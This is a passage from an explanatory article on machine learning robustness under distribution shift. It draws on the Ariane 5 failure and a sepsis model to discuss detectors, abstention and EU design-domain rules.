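The third difference is that the inertial unit detected its overflow and reported a failure, whereas a model usually returns a wrong answer in the same form as a right one. *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, an undated article from Georgetown University's CSET, says that machine learning systems handle change badly and are "not even good at noticing" it. It describes trading algorithms that reacted when the Associated Press, normally a reliable source, falsely reported an explosion that no other reliable source had mentioned.

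On Flight 501 the exception caused the failure, whereas a silent error in BH would have been harmless. With a trained model, people use the output itself, so a silent error is the main danger. The exception was also a poor warning of unfamiliar conditions, because it came only when BH exceeded the 16-bit range, long after the rocket had left the flight conditions of Ariane 4.

### How a program can detect unfamiliar inputs

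A detector could have given an earlier warning by comparing BH with its highest value on Ariane 4. The earlier estimate assumed that BH reached its limit 30 seconds after lift-off on Ariane 5, that it grew a fifth as fast on Ariane 4, and that alignment ran until 40 seconds after lift-off. If BH grew with the nth power of time, Ariane 5 passed Ariane 4's highest value at:

t = 40 / 5^(1/n) seconds

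| Assumed growth of BH | Time after lift-off | Warning before the overflow |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to time (n = 1) | 8 seconds | 22 seconds |
| With the square of time (n = 2) | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| With the cube of time (n = 3) | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

A warning in flight would have helped only if the engineers had prepared a response, such as stopping the alignment function. A warning during a simulation before launch would have been much more useful.

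The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs to a trained model is to use the model's own confidence. A classifier gives a probability for each possible answer, and the detector flags the input if the highest probability is low. This works when unfamiliar inputs make the model less confident, but some make it more confident. Suppose a model like Epic's first version calculates a score of 2x from a single measurement x and converts it to a probability with the usual logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 1 the probability is 88%. At x = 10, which may be far beyond anything in the training data, it is more than 99.999999%.

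A second method measures how far an input lies from the training data, without using the model's output. A good distance measure accounts for combinations of values. Among adults, a height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 45 kilograms are each ordinary, but a person with both is very unusual. For images, the detector usually compares features extracted by a neural network rather than pixels, because two photographs of the same runway can differ in nearly every pixel.

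A third method examines a stream of inputs, because one dark image means little but 50 in a row suggest nightfall. One version works like a series of bets:

1. The detector gives each new input a strangeness score and ranks it against earlier inputs.
2. It bets that the input will rank in the stranger half. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 if the bet wins and by 0.5 if it loses.
3. If nothing has changed, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the stake does not tend to grow.
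4. It raises an alert if the stake reaches 100.

A sequence of fair bets like this is called a martingale, and the chance of the stake ever reaching 100 without a change is provably at most 1%. Twelve strange inputs in a row would raise the stake to about 130. If 90% of inputs were strange, the stake would typically reach 100 after about 16 inputs.

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) uses two such monitors to identify the kind of change that has happened. For an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, one monitor tracks the images and the other tracks the model's estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A new airport changes both, because the runway looks different and may have a different width. A deteriorating camera changes the images but should not change the aircraft's real distances from the centreline.

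### What detectors miss

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) tested three detectors on a simulated aircraft that taxied using a camera and a neural network trained in daylight. As evening fell, the system failed at 6:20 pm. The paper's own method raised an alert 68 minutes before the failure, a second method 50 minutes before, and a third 65 minutes after. The earliest alert left plenty of time to stop an aircraft on the ground, but a user relying on the third method would have been warned too late. The paper also notes that an adversary free to choose any change could evade every possible detector.

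In tests like this one, researchers choose the change. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most papers tested detectors on images with artificial disturbances. Some used driving simulators to vary the weather and light. A detector that performs well on added noise may still miss a new type of vehicle or an unusual road layout, so published results probably overstate how well detectors work in service.

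An input detector also cannot find a change in the relation between input and outcome, such as a new definition of sepsis, because the patient records look the same. Besides covariate shift, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists semantic and concept shifts, which raise this difficulty because they involve the labels as well as the inputs.

A change in a model's input data is not necessarily a failure. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026), on AI models that run aboard satellites, separates three states. In the first, the incoming data have changed. In the second, the change coincides with inconsistent behaviour by the model, so its reliability is in question. In the third, labelled data or outside evidence confirm that the model is doing its task worse. A detector can establish only the first. On Flight 501, BH had already changed in this sense when it passed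 its highest Ariane 4 value, but the failure came only when it overflowed.

False alarms are a bigger problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are unfamiliar, it flags 9 or 10 of those and about 500 ordinary ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. People who receive these alarms will probably start to ignore them.

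*Orbit-AWARE* describes a further difficulty when the model selects the data that people see. A satellite can collect more images than it can transmit, so a model ranks them. If a change makes the model rank unimportant images too highly, they crowd out the important ones. Those images may never reach the ground, so engineers don't have the data they need to discover the mistake. The paper suggests keeping some observations outside the model's ranking. A satellite that sends 1,000 images a day could, for example, choose 20 of them at random.

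This recent work explains the limits of detection more than it measures them. The timed comparison of detectors dates from 2022 and covers one simulated aircraft, so it is weak evidence about how well detectors would work for the much larger models of 2026.

### Stop, abstain or give the best available answer

Once a detector flags an input, the system can shut down, abstain on that case, or give its best answer with a warning. For the inertial unit, Lions and colleagues preferred confining the exception or sending best-effort data rather than shutting down completely.

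| Response | Inertial unit after lift-off | Sepsis model in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | The rocket is lost if both units do it | Clinicians continue without alerts |
| Abstain | The unit stops alignment and goes on calculating attitude | The model gives no score for one patient and tells staff why |
| Best effort | The unit sends attitude data marked as suspect | The model gives a score with a warning |

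The best choice depends mainly on what happens without an answer. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, W the cost of a wrong answer and A the cost of abstaining. Abstaining is better when:

p × W > A

If a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and a human review a loss of 5, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error is above 5%. After lift-off, sending no attitude data is as bad as sending wrong data, because a rocket without attitude data is lost. Even very doubtful data are then worth sending, which is why Lions and colleagues recommended that sensors keep sending best-effort data. On the pad, stopping only delays the launch, so the unit should stop if its data are doubtful. Similarly, the University of Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because its clinicians could still diagnose patients themselves.

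The rule depends on a good estimate of p, and distribution shift makes that estimate unreliable. The logistic example above would give almost no chance of error for the inputs on which its answer deserved the least trust. For unfamiliar inputs, a designer should therefore probably set p from the detector's alarm instead of the model's confidence.

The Board's advice to keep sending best-effort data also relied on a separation between functions that most trained models lack. The exception came from the alignment function, while the attitude calculation beside it was sound, so the unit's best effort would have been good. A neural network uses the same trained weights for every answer. If an input is unfamiliar, the network has no unaffected part to fall back on, and its best effort is the suspect answer. Designers can restore some separation by adding a backup, such as a simple fixed rule or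 a person.

Abstention can fail as the inertial units did, by putting every case on the backup at once. If a model abstains on 1% of 10,000 cases a day, staff must review 100. If a distribution shift raises the share to 40%, they must review 4,000. The jump in sepsis alerts in the early weeks of COVID-19 was a mild example. A plan for abstention therefore has to account for how many cases staff can review during such a shift.

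### Operating conditions in European guidance and law

In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, asks for the kind of statement the Ariane unit lacked. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers must define an operational design domain for each component that contains a trained model, which is the set of operating conditions in which the component must work as expected. The domain must also provide a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the training data. If it includes landings at night, for example, developers need data from landings at night.

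*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) explains why the second part is necessary. In traditional aviation engineering, engineers design a function for the conditions stated in the requirements, but a machine-learned function comes from data, so conditions missing from the data are missing from the design. The paper's example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of conditions such as speed and altitude in which it can fly. Combinations matter because a speed that is safe near the ground can be too slow in the thin air at high altitude.

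A rule like this would have made it much harder for the Ariane partners to leave the trajectory out of the inertial unit's specification. It resembles the Board's recommendation, reprinted by ESA, to identify every implicit assumption about the values equipment supplies and check it against the restrictions on that equipment's use. But a design domain is useful only if it lists the conditions that affect the model. A domain of "adult hospital patients" would have included Michigan, where Epic's first model performed poorly.

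Listing more conditions soon creates more combinations than any developer can cover. Ten conditions with five levels each give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. Epic's 405,000 encounters would have covered about 4% of these even if each had been a different combination. Many combinations never occur, and a model can often handle those that lie between its examples, but a stated domain still cannot guarantee performance at every point inside it.

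The European space sector's handbook on machine learning (ECSS, 2024) covers operational design, a bounding region for a model, and the robustness of a closed loop driven by a neural network. The last of these is close to the full-system test that the inertial unit never had.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea beyond aviation. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. For systems it classes as high-risk, the training and testing data must reflect the setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. The provider must tell customers about the system's limitations. Customers must follow the instructions and, where they control the input data, make sure that the data suit the intended purpose. A hospital or employer would therefore share responsibility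 for noticing that its cases differed from the training data, although it might know little about those data.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Most of the duties will not apply directly to aircraft, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

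The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It suggests technical redundancy, including backup plans, as one way to achieve this. It does not require the backup to differ from the original, so a provider might offer a second copy of the same model, which would give the same wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs.
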